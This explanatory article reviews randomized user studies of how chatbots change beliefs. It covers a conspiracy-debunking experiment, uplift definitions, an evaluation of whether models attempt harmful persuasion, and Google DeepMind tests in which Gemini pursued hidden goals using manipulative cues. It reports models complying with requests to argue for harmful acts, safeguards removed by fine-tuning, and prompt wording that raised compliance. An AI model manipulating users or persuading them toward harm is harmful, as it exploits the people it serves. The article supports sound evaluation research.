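# Randomized user studies of how AI systems change people's beliefs, decisions and behavior

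## How a randomized user study of an AI system works

A randomized user study of an AI system is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people either to use the system or to do something else, then measure the effects on them. The design is familiar from medicine, where it is called a randomized controlled trial, and psychologists and economists have long used it too. With AI systems, researchers use it to test whether talking with a chatbot changes what people believe, whether people follow a program's advice when it is wrong, or whether a tool lets novices do work they otherwise couldn't. Developers and governments want to know this partly for safety reasons, because a system that changes many minds or makes dangerous work easier may pose a risk that people can't detect by reading its output.

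*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) is a much-publicized early example of such a study. Psychologists had mostly explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they satisfy, such as a wish for certainty or control, which implies that evidence should do little to change them. The three researchers suspected that earlier corrections had failed because each believer has different evidence, and a standard rebuttal misses most of it. A large language model, the kind of program that produces a chatbot's text, can answer the particular points a person raises.

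### One participant's path

Participants in this experiment were first told on a consent screen that taking part was voluntary and that other researchers might later receive the data with identifying details removed, according to the study's public archive, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). In the first of the two studies, participants then rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, did an unrelated task, and described in their own words a theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed each description into a short statement. Each participant then rated their own statement from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), which gave the researchers their first measurement.

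The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of two groups. Sixty percent went into the treatment group, where the model discussed the conspiracy theory with them. The researchers gave the model each participant's reasons and rating and instructed it to persuade the participant that the theory lacked support. The other 40% formed the control group and had a conversation of the same structure about a neutral topic. The control condition is whatever participants get in place of the AI treatment. A neutral chat is an active control because it gives people a comparable activity instead of leaving them idle. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers told all participants that they were talking to an AI.

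She then rated the statement again. In the first study, the researchers also asked participants for further ratings 10 days and two months later.

A study normally ends with a debriefing, in which the researchers tell participants what was hidden and correct anything that was false. Costello and colleagues chose not to deceive participants about the AI, and their model argued against false beliefs, so there was far less to correct than in a study where a chatbot argues for a false belief.

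### Why chance assignment permits a causal claim

Suppose a researcher surveyed believers in a conspiracy theory and found that those who had chosen to discuss it with a chatbot were less convinced than the others. The chatbot might have changed their minds, or people who already had doubts might have been more likely to look for a counterargument. More surveying can't fully separate these explanations, because the researcher can never list every way the two groups differ.

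Random assignment removes the problem because a random draw does not depend on a person's age, stubbornness or trust in technology, or on traits nobody thought to record. The two groups are therefore similar on average before the conversation starts, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance alone would be likely to produce. If the groups differ afterwards by more than that, the conversation is the remaining explanation.

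The reasoning can be put more exactly. Each participant has two possible outcomes: the belief she would hold after the AI treatment, written Y(1), and the belief she would hold after the control condition, written Y(0). The effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can ever observe it, since she goes through only one of the two conversations. What researchers can estimate is the average treatment effect, the mean outcome under the AI treatment minus the mean outcome under control:

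ATE = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0)

Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the treated group's mean is an unbiased estimate of the average outcome if every participant had been treated, and the control group's mean is an unbiased estimate of the average outcome if none had been.

Suppose average belief falls from 70 to 58 in the AI group and from 70 to 68 in the control group. Without the control group, we would attribute all 12 points of the fall to the AI, rather than 10.

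| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 70 | 58 | −12 |
| Control conversation | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| Average treatment effect | | | −10 |

Ratings fell by 12 points in the AI group, but they also fell by 2 points in the control group, where nobody argued with the participants. People may answer more cautiously the second time, or guess what the researchers hope to see. A study that admits only people with high first ratings will also include some who felt unusually convinced that day, and their next rating will tend to be lower whatever happens in between. The AI group would have drifted in the same way, so the effect of the AI is (−12) − (−2) = −10 points. When the groups start at slightly different levels, researchers usually fit a regression that adjusts for the first rating, which serves the same purpose.

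In Costello and colleagues' first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) from 13.8 to 19.7. In the second study, which used slightly different questions, the difference was 12.3 points. The "about 20%" that newspapers reported is the fall within the treatment group as a share of its own starting level, which was 21.4% in the first study and 19.4% in the second. Belief fell by 1.0% and 2.9% in the control groups, so the dialogue accounts for nearly all of the drop. The researchers found no significant return toward the old beliefs at either of the two follow-ups.

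An average effect also doesn't show how much the change varied between people. An effect of −10 could mean that everyone moved down 10 points, or that a fifth of the participants moved down 50 points and the rest didn't move. In the first conspiracy study, 27.4% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. People below the midpoint were counted as no longer believing the theory. Researchers use the term heterogeneity for variation in an effect between people, topics, places or models.

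### What an output-only test measures instead

Most safety testing of AI models doesn't measure how the models affect people. An output-only test gives a model a fixed set of prompts and scores what it writes. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* that people may still write the prompts or grade the answers in these tests. An output-only test of persuasion, for example, might ask graders or a second model how convincing an argument looks, while a user study measures whether readers change their minds.

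Tests of a model's outputs alone can overstate or understate its harm to users. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a model that often produces falsehoods may do little damage if users notice and reject them, while some harms appear only as a person and a model respond to each other over several turns. They cite Lee and colleagues (2022), who tested several models on five interactive tasks and found that the model that performed better without a user did not always perform better with one. But output-only tests are cheaper and quicker to repeat, so a developer can run one on every new version of a model, which is a big advantage when recruiting people takes weeks.

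### What researchers measure, and what they call it

Belief is only one possible outcome.

| Outcome | What the researchers record |
|---|---|
| Belief | How true a participant rates a statement before and after |
| Intention | What the participant expects to do, such as vote or join a protest |
| Decision | Which option the participant picks, for instance between two investments |
| Reliance | How far a decision follows the AI's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong |
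| Costly action | What the participant gives up, such as part of the study payment for a charity |
| Wellbeing | Mood, loneliness or similar states, usually by questionnaire |

A result for one outcome, such as people's beliefs, may not hold for another, such as their behavior. Someone may rate a charity more highly after a chat with an AI system but not donate to it.

In this field, persuasion means any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behavior, including influence by fair argument. Harmful manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. Researchers can't distinguish the two from a rating scale alone, because a chatbot that presents accurate evidence and one that invents a frightening deadline could both shift people's ratings by 10 points. They have to look at the conversations or at what participants understood. The conspiracy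 experiment was a study of persuasion by evidence, though its instructions told the model to persuade "very effectively".

Organizations define "uplift" differently. In its most useful sense, it is the gain in what a person can do with AI over what the same person could do without it. Nobody can observe the same person in both conditions at once, so an uplift study compares groups, often one with AI tools and one with ordinary internet access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for such experiments, compares how organizations used the word in documents from 2024 and 2025. The research institute RAND counted any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, meant studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real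 world. Anthropic also used the word mainly in connection with dangerous weapons, without defining a method. OpenAI seldom used the word, and applied it to improvements from one model version to the next. A reader told that a model gives "no significant uplift" therefore needs to know which definition is being used. The word also implies improvement, although a treatment effect can be zero or negative.

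### Four ways a study can mislead

Random assignment supports only the inference that the AI caused the difference seen among these participants, so a study can still have other faults. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* classifies the possible faults using the four kinds of validity distinguished by the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002).

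*Construct validity* is the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. AI poses a particular risk to it because a model's fluent and plentiful text can raise a score without any gain in the human skill being measured. In the conspiracy experiment, the model wrote the statement that participants rated, so if it misstated what a person believed, the rating measured something else. Costello and colleagues set aside the 3.6% of first-study participants whose theory the model had summarized inaccurately. They also separately analyzed 303 people whose theory closely matched one of the 15 standard items, which the model had not worded. The effect on those items was 12.0 points, smaller than 16.8 but still large, so the model's wording cannot account for the result.

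A study has *internal validity* if the difference between its groups comes from the AI. The characteristic threat is contamination, which happens when control participants use AI too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now include AI in their results and that control participants may use commercial chatbots after hours. In a study of uplift, this makes the two groups more alike, so researchers will tend to underestimate what the AI adds. Contamination is harder to prevent than in a drug trial, because participants can usually get access to AI on their own. In their second study, Costello and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop participants from using a language model to fill in the answers.

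Dropout also threatens internal validity. If people the AI failed to convince are more likely to skip the follow-up survey, the effect will look more durable than it is. In one study, about 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief, the estimated effect was still 12.7 points.

*External validity* is how far a finding extends to other people, tasks, settings and systems. AI systems soon go out of date. The 2024 result came from GPT-4 Turbo under one set of instructions, and developers have since replaced that model several times. Samples are another limit. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 21 evaluations with human users and found that few targeted a specific population or justified their choice of participants. The conspiracy experiment's sampling was fairly good within one country. Its first sample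 matched the American census on age, gender, race and ethnicity, and a supplementary study with less attentive survey-takers still found an effect of 11 points. Later work has covered other questions and models. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the dialogue to find out why it works, and New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments with two of Google's Gemini models on theories about events only days old.

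*Statistical conclusion validity* is the extent to which a study's data support its statistical claims. A study with too few participants may miss a real effect or badly misjudge its size. Studies of AI also give researchers more choices, because they can vary the model, its settings and every word of its instructions. Someone who tries 20 prompts and reports only the one that worked may be reporting a chance result. Researchers usually guard against this by committing to a written plan beforehand. The 2026 guidelines also recommend a stricter significance threshold for claims of a new causal effect, 0.005 instead of the customary 0.05. The p-values for the main effects in the conspiracy experiment are well below 0.005.

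### The 2026 correction

A well-designed study can still have errors in how its data are handled. In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the conspiracy article. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis had not followed the published description of the screening criteria, and that an error in merging code had left extraneous rows in the public dataset. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings would change (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

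In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers with complete ratings before and after the dialogue, down from 2,190 in the original article. The corrected summary still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained two months later. The estimates of 16.8 and 12.3 points come from the original analysis, so their rough size is more reliable than their exact values.

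Replication by people outside the team gives the results better support. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced them in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Those experiments used new participants, so errors in the original data file could not affect them. Such errors are common enough that the 2026 guidelines add transparency as a fifth principle alongside the four kinds of validity. The guidelines cite research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

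## Three views of what these studies can show

Researchers disagree about what even an error-free randomized user study can show about an AI system's danger to the public. Some hold that only studies of people can measure influence. Others would rather test the model's own behavior before release, which is quicker and exposes nobody to harm. Several political scientists and communication researchers accept that chatbots persuade people in experiments but doubt that the experiments resemble everyday life. The groups overlap. For example, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who ran the conspiracy experiment on people, also worked on a test of model behavior that needs no participants.

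### Only studies of people can measure influence

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on her team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen says an AI system influences someone if it gets them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't have. Measuring influence therefore requires a comparison with what would have happened without the AI, which a transcript can't show. She adds that influence depends on the user, the length of the interaction and the context. An argument may sway one reader but not another because they started with different views, and small effects may build up over repeated conversations. For these reasons, she calls randomized controlled trials the "gold standard" for measuring effects on behavior and psychology.

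Her team has studied nearly 100,000 people. In one trial, 3,500 participants talked for a month with models that the researchers had adjusted to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over time, participants wanted the AI's company more but enjoyed it less. Someone grading the models' replies for warmth or safety could not have discovered this.

Ibrahim and colleagues call studies of this kind human interaction evaluations, a term they take from Weidinger and colleagues (2023). They define one as an assessment of the process or the outcome of a person engaging with a model, or of both. To study the process, researchers keep a log of what the person typed and changed and what the model replied. The proposal also asks researchers to state which of three risks they are measuring:

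- Absolute risk is the whole risk that comes with using the model.
- Marginal risk is what the model adds to a baseline, such as a search engine or a human adviser.
- Residual risk is what remains after the developer has put safeguards in place.

Among the 21 evaluations that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed, the earlier ones often measured absolute risk, while more recent ones tended to measure marginal risk.

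They sketch a study of hiring as an example. Some participants would judge job candidates alone, and others would have help from one of five Llama models, which would summarize applications and score each candidate. The researchers would record how much the model's score influenced participants' final decisions, both when the score was right and when it was wrong. They would also record how often participants asked follow-up questions and how much they later regretted their choices.

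Researchers can also study deliberate misuse in this way. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to measure "harmful capability uplift", or how much more able a user is to cause harm with an AI system than with conventional tools. They consider existing methods inadequate for this. In red teaming, for instance, testers try to get harmful output from a model, but they don't test whether a user could act on it or could have found the same information through a web search.

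Their minimum design has three conditions: people working with ordinary tools but no AI, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Researchers need the AI-alone condition to find out whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. The main measure is a ratio:

U = HAI / H

Here H is people's performance without the AI and HAI is people's performance with it. If 10% of participants complete a task unaided and 30% complete it with the model, U is 3. If nobody succeeds unaided and someone succeeds with the model, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning sign that needs the closest scrutiny.

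The ratio makes different tasks easy to compare, but it doesn't show how common success is, since a rise from 1% to 3% also gives a U of 3. An infinite value can occur by chance. If one novice in ten could do the task unaided, a control group of 20 would contain no successes about 12% of the time.

### Test the model's behavior before release

Researchers can't ethically let a chatbot try to recruit participants into a terrorist group to see how many would join, but they can check whether the chatbot would try. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the Attempt to Persuade Eval, a test that the AI safety research organization FAR.AI built for this purpose.

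The test uses three models. The model under test is told to persuade a user of some statement. A second model plays the user, who starts with a set belief and replies to the arguments. A third, which takes no part in the conversation, judges whether the persuader's messages contain an attempt to persuade. Kowal and colleagues don't trust language models to imitate how human beliefs change, so the score doesn't depend on whether the simulated user is persuaded. The 600 topics fall into six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions such as "cake is better than pie", controversial opinions, conspiracy theories, undermining human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts such as abducting people for ransom.

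Kowal and colleagues argue for counting attempts partly because of cost and ethics, and partly because studies of success miss some of the harm. An attempt that seems to fail may still create doubt, or might have succeeded with a vulnerable person whom the researchers didn't recruit. With violent crime, even a very low success rate would matter. If a model could talk one person in 10,000 into violence, a study of 1,000 people would probably record no successes, but a million conversations would produce about 100.

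Another argument is moral and doesn't depend on consequences. Most people would blame a recruiter who tried to talk a teenager into an attack, even if the teenager refused. A developer can reasonably hold its model to the same standard, in which case the developer needs to know only whether the model made the attempt.

In the 2025 results, every model argued for the harmless statements, and many also argued for the harmful ones. Claude Opus 4, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade in around 30% of cases on the most extreme topics. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the time on plainly harmful topics, but almost never after the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful examples to break its safeguards. The researchers reported their findings to Google, and by the time they published, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme positions over 50 percentage points less often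 than the versions they first tested.

The improvement didn't carry over to Google's next model. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, ran the test six months later on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for plainly harmful acts, though they still complied with most requests to promote conspiracy theories. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same harmful topics. Across successive releases of Gemini Pro, the rate swung widely with no overall trend, so a developer that tested only one release could have been wrong about the next.

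The results depend on the model's settings, however. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade on about 90% of plainly harmful topics when set to do little reasoning before it answered, but on only about 25% when set to do more. The wording of the prompt mattered less. The rate was 75% without the two sentences that described the exchange as a research study and urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it.

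The test also measures something narrower than its name might suggest, which is whether a model complies when someone asks it to persuade. It does not measure *propensity*, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, because an attempt to persuade can consist entirely of plain argument. It also does not measure *efficacy*, which is how far people's beliefs or behavior change after they use the model, because a model that complies may argue badly. Measuring efficacy still requires studies with people.

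### Paid studies misstate real influence

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) base much of their case about AI and elections on the point that a persuasive message has no effect on someone who never sees it. Voters have limited attention, and political messages compete for it with each other and with entertainment. In most experiments, researchers remove that obstacle by paying participants to talk to the chatbot. Simon and Altay accept that these conversations can change people's opinions, but they think it is unclear whether people would engage in the same way if they weren't paid.

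Simon and Altay also argue that political advertisers have long spent enormous sums for little measurable effect. A 2017 analysis by Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. People tend to adjust their views only slightly when they get new information, and they look for sources they already agree with. Simon and Altay expect many conspiracy believers to dismiss chatbots as biased, as they already dismiss Wikipedia.

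Kalla also worked on a more formal version of the argument. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, borrow from the political scientist John Zaller the idea that persuasion has two steps. A voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Researchers who assign people to a conversation have arranged the first step themselves, so they measure only the second. In simple terms:

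share of voters persuaded = share who receive the message × share of those whom it persuades

In an experiment, a chatbot that persuades 10% of the people who talk with it looks ten times as powerful as an advertisement that persuades 1% of the people who watch it. But if a campaign can get only 1% of voters to talk with the chatbot and can show the advertisement to 60%, the chatbot persuades 0.1% of voters and the advertisement 0.6%. Chen and colleagues, however, estimated that the chatbot cost less per persuaded voter than traditional campaigning, though it was much harder to use on a large scale.

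Weak comparisons can distort the results as well. Chen and colleagues point out that studies of AI conversations typically include no human persuader or real campaign material, so they can't show whether AI poses a new threat or matches an old one. Studies that do include human persuaders often give them little reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) notes that this may understate how persuasive people can be, which would make the AI look better than it is. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues suspect that studies using a single AI-written message underestimate what a full conversation could achieve.

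The argument about exposure is strongest for mass persuasion, where a campaign has to reach people who aren't looking for it. It is weaker for people who already confide in a chatbot every day, and it barely applies to people who seek a model's help to build a weapon, because both groups go to the AI themselves.

### Where the views agree

Few of these researchers think it is enough to ask people how persuasive a text seems. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed the persuasion risk of its o1 model, because how effective a message seems rarely corresponds to how effective it is. Simon and Altay make a similar complaint, and Vaccaro and colleagues object more broadly that raters judge a model without being changed by it. FAR.AI avoids the problem by using its evaluator model only to judge whether an attempt to persuade took place.

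Supporters of human studies also see the value of automated tests. Gausen says these tests give a "really valuable signal" and that developers can run them regularly. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that a large human study can take months while models change from week to week. They propose fitting a statistical model that predicts uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, and reserving human trials for spot checks and alarming predictions. Kowal and colleagues, for their part, call human experiments "maximally realistic".

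Some researchers who run large persuasion experiments share the concern about exposure. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study funded by the AI Security Institute, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) grant that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness when the aim is to sway a mass audience. They also acknowledge that the conversations in which their AI was most persuasive, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Chen and colleagues concede in turn that they expect the risk to grow as models improve and more people use chatbots.

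### Where they disagree

The remaining disagreements concern nine questions.

1. *Do a model's outputs predict its effect on people?* Gausen thinks the effect depends too much on the reader, while Vaccaro and colleagues hope to forecast it from benchmarks. Google DeepMind's researchers, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), object that earlier experiments with people didn't track how often models used manipulative cues.

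2. *What should the AI be compared with?* Costello and colleagues used a neutral chat, Chen and colleagues want real campaign material, and Vaccaro and colleagues want people with ordinary tools such as web search.

3. *Do changed beliefs lead to changed actions?* Many studies stop at attitudes, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) warns that such findings "may generalize poorly to behaviour".

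4. *How should researchers measure reliance on AI advice?* Ibrahim and colleagues suggest weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves. Following good advice does no harm, so the measure needs some way to separate sensible trust from overreliance.

5. *How long do effects last?* Gausen expects influence to accumulate with repeated use. Simon and Altay doubt that new information often produces lasting changes, especially in politics.

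6. *Do results hold outside paid studies?* Simon and Altay doubt it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots each week, sometimes about politics.

7. *How many participants does a study need?* Google reported no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than its predecessor. Kowal and colleagues reply that its study had too little data to detect even a large increase.

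8. *How far may a study go in inducing harm?* Kowal and colleagues rule out testing extremist persuasion on people. Vaccaro and colleagues would use safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and Ibrahim and colleagues think that training and debriefing participants can reduce some of the risks.

9. *Should the results decide whether a developer releases a model?* Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to become standard practice and to inform release criteria, and Kowal and colleagues want developers to test for harmful persuasion attempts before deployment. Simon and Altay worry that a focus on AI draws attention away from more serious threats to elections, such as voter disenfranchisement.

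## Do a model's outputs predict its effect on people?

If developers could tell from a model's transcripts how much it would influence people, they could skip most human trials. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, reports experiments that measured both the model's manipulative language and whether people changed their minds. If the two went together, a developer could count manipulative language before release and use the count as a warning. Some of the results also appear in the company's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro.

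### Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

The researchers recruited 10,101 people through crowd-work platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. They ran nine studies, one each on policy, finance and health in each country. In the policy studies, participants considered a proposal from their own country, such as a reform of farm subsidies in India. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements, a fast-acting one that carried more risk and a slower, gentler one.

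Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. In the manipulation group, Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal of moving the participant toward one option, and the researchers instructed it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the goal-only group, it also had a hidden goal, but the researchers didn't instruct it to manipulate and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Conversations in both groups ran for at least five exchanges. The control group read information cards instead of talking with the model. The cards also favored one option, so the experiments compare one-sided conversation with one-sided reading.

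The researchers counted two kinds of belief change, and each participant could show only one of them. Someone who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards could *flip* by crossing the midpoint of 50. Someone who began on the same side, or at exactly 50, could *strengthen* by moving at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so a person who supported a policy at 60 had to reach 80. These thresholds make the results easy to count but lose information about how far people moved. A move from 5 to 45 isn't counted, even though it is much larger than a move from 49 to 51, which counts as a flip.

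Participants then had two chances to act on their final opinion. One involved no money. They could sign a petition in the policy studies, or ask to speak with a financial or health adviser in the others. The other put part of their pay at stake. They could donate some of their bonus to a campaign group, invest an extra bonus in the strategy they had just chosen, or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply of the supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements. Each study ended with a debriefing and a compulsory quiz on it.

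They report the main results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who don't. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Take belief flips in the finance studies:

| Group | Flipped | Didn't flip | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 327 | 175 | 1.87 |
| Cards | 153 | 282 | 0.54 |

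The odds ratio is (327 / 175) ÷ (153 / 282) = 3.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 4.51. In the manipulation group 65% flipped, compared with 35% in the card group, so people who talked with Gemini were a little less than twice as likely to flip, not 3.44 times as likely. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio makes the difference between groups look larger than the percentages do.

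### Three times the manipulation, similar results

A second language model searched Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant, casting doubt on the participant's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. The researchers limited the search to the policy studies because they had checked its accuracy only on that subject. They found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies in the manipulation group and 8.8% in the goal-only group, where nobody had told Gemini to manipulate.

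The outcomes differed far less between the two AI groups. Among policy participants who began on the opposite side, about 49% of the manipulation group and 46% of the goal-only group switched sides, compared with 31% of those who read cards. About 40% of the manipulation group signed the petition, as did 39% of the goal-only group and 34% of the card group. In each AI group 15% donated, compared with 12% of the card group, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two AI groups.

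The table below shows the results for all three subjects. Each cell gives the odds ratio relative to the cards, first for the manipulation group and then for the goal-only group.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Signed petition or sought advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
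| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The two AI groups differed significantly in only 3 of these 12 comparisons: strengthened belief in finance, and both belief measures in health. The researchers conclude that how often a model manipulates does not reliably predict how much it changes people.

That conclusion is fair, but the table doesn't prove that manipulation has no effect. The manipulation group changed more in all three significant comparisons, and its odds ratio is higher in 11 of the 12 cells and tied in the other. The 12 results aren't independent, because the same people contribute to several cells, but a small effect would produce this pattern. In the policy studies, the gap in belief flips is about 3 points, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 6, so an effect of 8 or 9 points would still fit the data.

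The instruction to manipulate may also have changed more than the number of cues. Only the goal-only group's model was told not to deceive, and a reply that uses its words to frighten someone has less room for evidence. The comparison between the AI groups therefore measures the combined effect of the instructions, not just the effect of the cues.

### Why the cue correlations are not causal

In the policy conversations, participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on participants' surroundings. No cue was associated with signing the petition or donating. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's public summary of the work, suggests that some tactics may be more likely than others to lead to harmful outcomes, but adds that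 this needs more research.

Nobody randomized the cues, such as appeals to fear. Gemini produced them during the conversation, partly in response to what the participant had written. Suppose 100 participants are stubborn and 100 are open-minded, and that 10% of the stubborn and 50% of the open-minded will flip whatever the model writes. Suppose the model also appeals to fear with 60 of the stubborn participants but only 20 of the open-minded ones. Of the 80 people who receive a fear appeal, 16 flip, or 20%. Of the 120 who don't, 44 flip, or 37%. Fear appeals seem to cut persuasion nearly in half, although in this example they have no effect.

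The topic of a conversation can also distort the apparent effect of fear appeals. For example, a policing policy may prompt talk of danger, and people may rarely change their minds about it. To measure the effect of fear appeals, researchers would have to randomly assign which conversations contain them.

The count also contains errors. The search model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that outside experts had labeled. On a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the model had flagged, it matched human labels only 57% of the time. Domain experts who reviewed some of these hard cases agreed with the model more than they did with ordinary readers, but still only weakly, at 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random errors in a measurement pull its correlations toward zero, so a real link between a cue and people's behavior could be too weak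 to detect.

### Differences between subjects and countries

Gemini's advantage over the cards was largest in finance and smallest in health. In the health studies, people in the goal-only group were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read cards. Health participants also rated the model as less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive than participants in the other studies did. The researchers suspect that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics kept it close to the information in its instructions and made the conversation duller.

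Some of the difference, however, comes from the cards. The finance cards imitated analysts' opinions, and only 17% of the people who read them strengthened their belief. The health cards imitated focus group reviews, and 58% did. In the manipulation group, 49% strengthened their belief after talking with Gemini about funds, and 59% did after talking with it about supplements. Yet the odds ratio comparing Gemini with the cards is 4.76 for finance and 1.04 for health. King writes that success in one domain does not predict success in another, but these studies can't separate a change in Gemini's persuasiveness from a change in the quality of the cards.

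The country comparisons also call for caution. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of the 12 listed in the study's appendix. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves in the policy and health studies, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their belief about a policy and to donate.

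The researchers infer that results on manipulation from one region may not hold in another. They may well be right, but their tests combine everyone in a country, including the people who only read cards. Indian participants might sign more petitions than British ones whether or not they talked with an AI system. Comparing the gap between the AI groups and the card group from country to country would test whether Gemini's influence varies.

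### Counting checkable claims

An output measure did predict persuasion in a much larger set of experiments, published in *Science* in 2025. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 language models on 707 political positions with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that tried to change their mind, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

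The researchers randomly varied which model a participant talked with, whether the model had extra training in persuasion, and whether it had personal information about the participant. They also gave the model one of eight sets of instructions. One set told it to offer plenty of facts and evidence. Others told it to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, to listen to the participant's views before arguing, or simply to be as persuasive as it could.

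GPT-4o then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. People apparently agree more easily on what counts as a checkable claim than on what counts as an unfair appeal to guilt.

Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion. Models told to use facts moved attitudes by 10.60 points on average, compared with 8.34 for models simply told to be persuasive. Across the eight sets of instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and the amount of persuasion was 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points. The number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all randomized conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had trained themselves.

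This is better evidence than the cue correlations. Hackenburg and colleagues explain in their preprint that they compared averages for each set of instructions because they had randomized the instructions but not the claims. Because of that randomization, stubborn participants can't account for the pattern. The pattern also doesn't seem limited to AI, because they found in their 2026 experiments that the number of claims also predicted how persuasive human experts were.

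The correlation does not prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because a model instructed to use facts may also write longer replies or sound more confident. It is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because it is based on only eight sets of instructions.

In one case, the extra claims clearly explain only part of the gain in persuasion. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about a third of a point, so something besides the number of claims must also have made the chosen replies more persuasive.

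Other factors had smaller or less predictable effects. Using personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Yet two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.50 points.

#### Persuasion and accuracy

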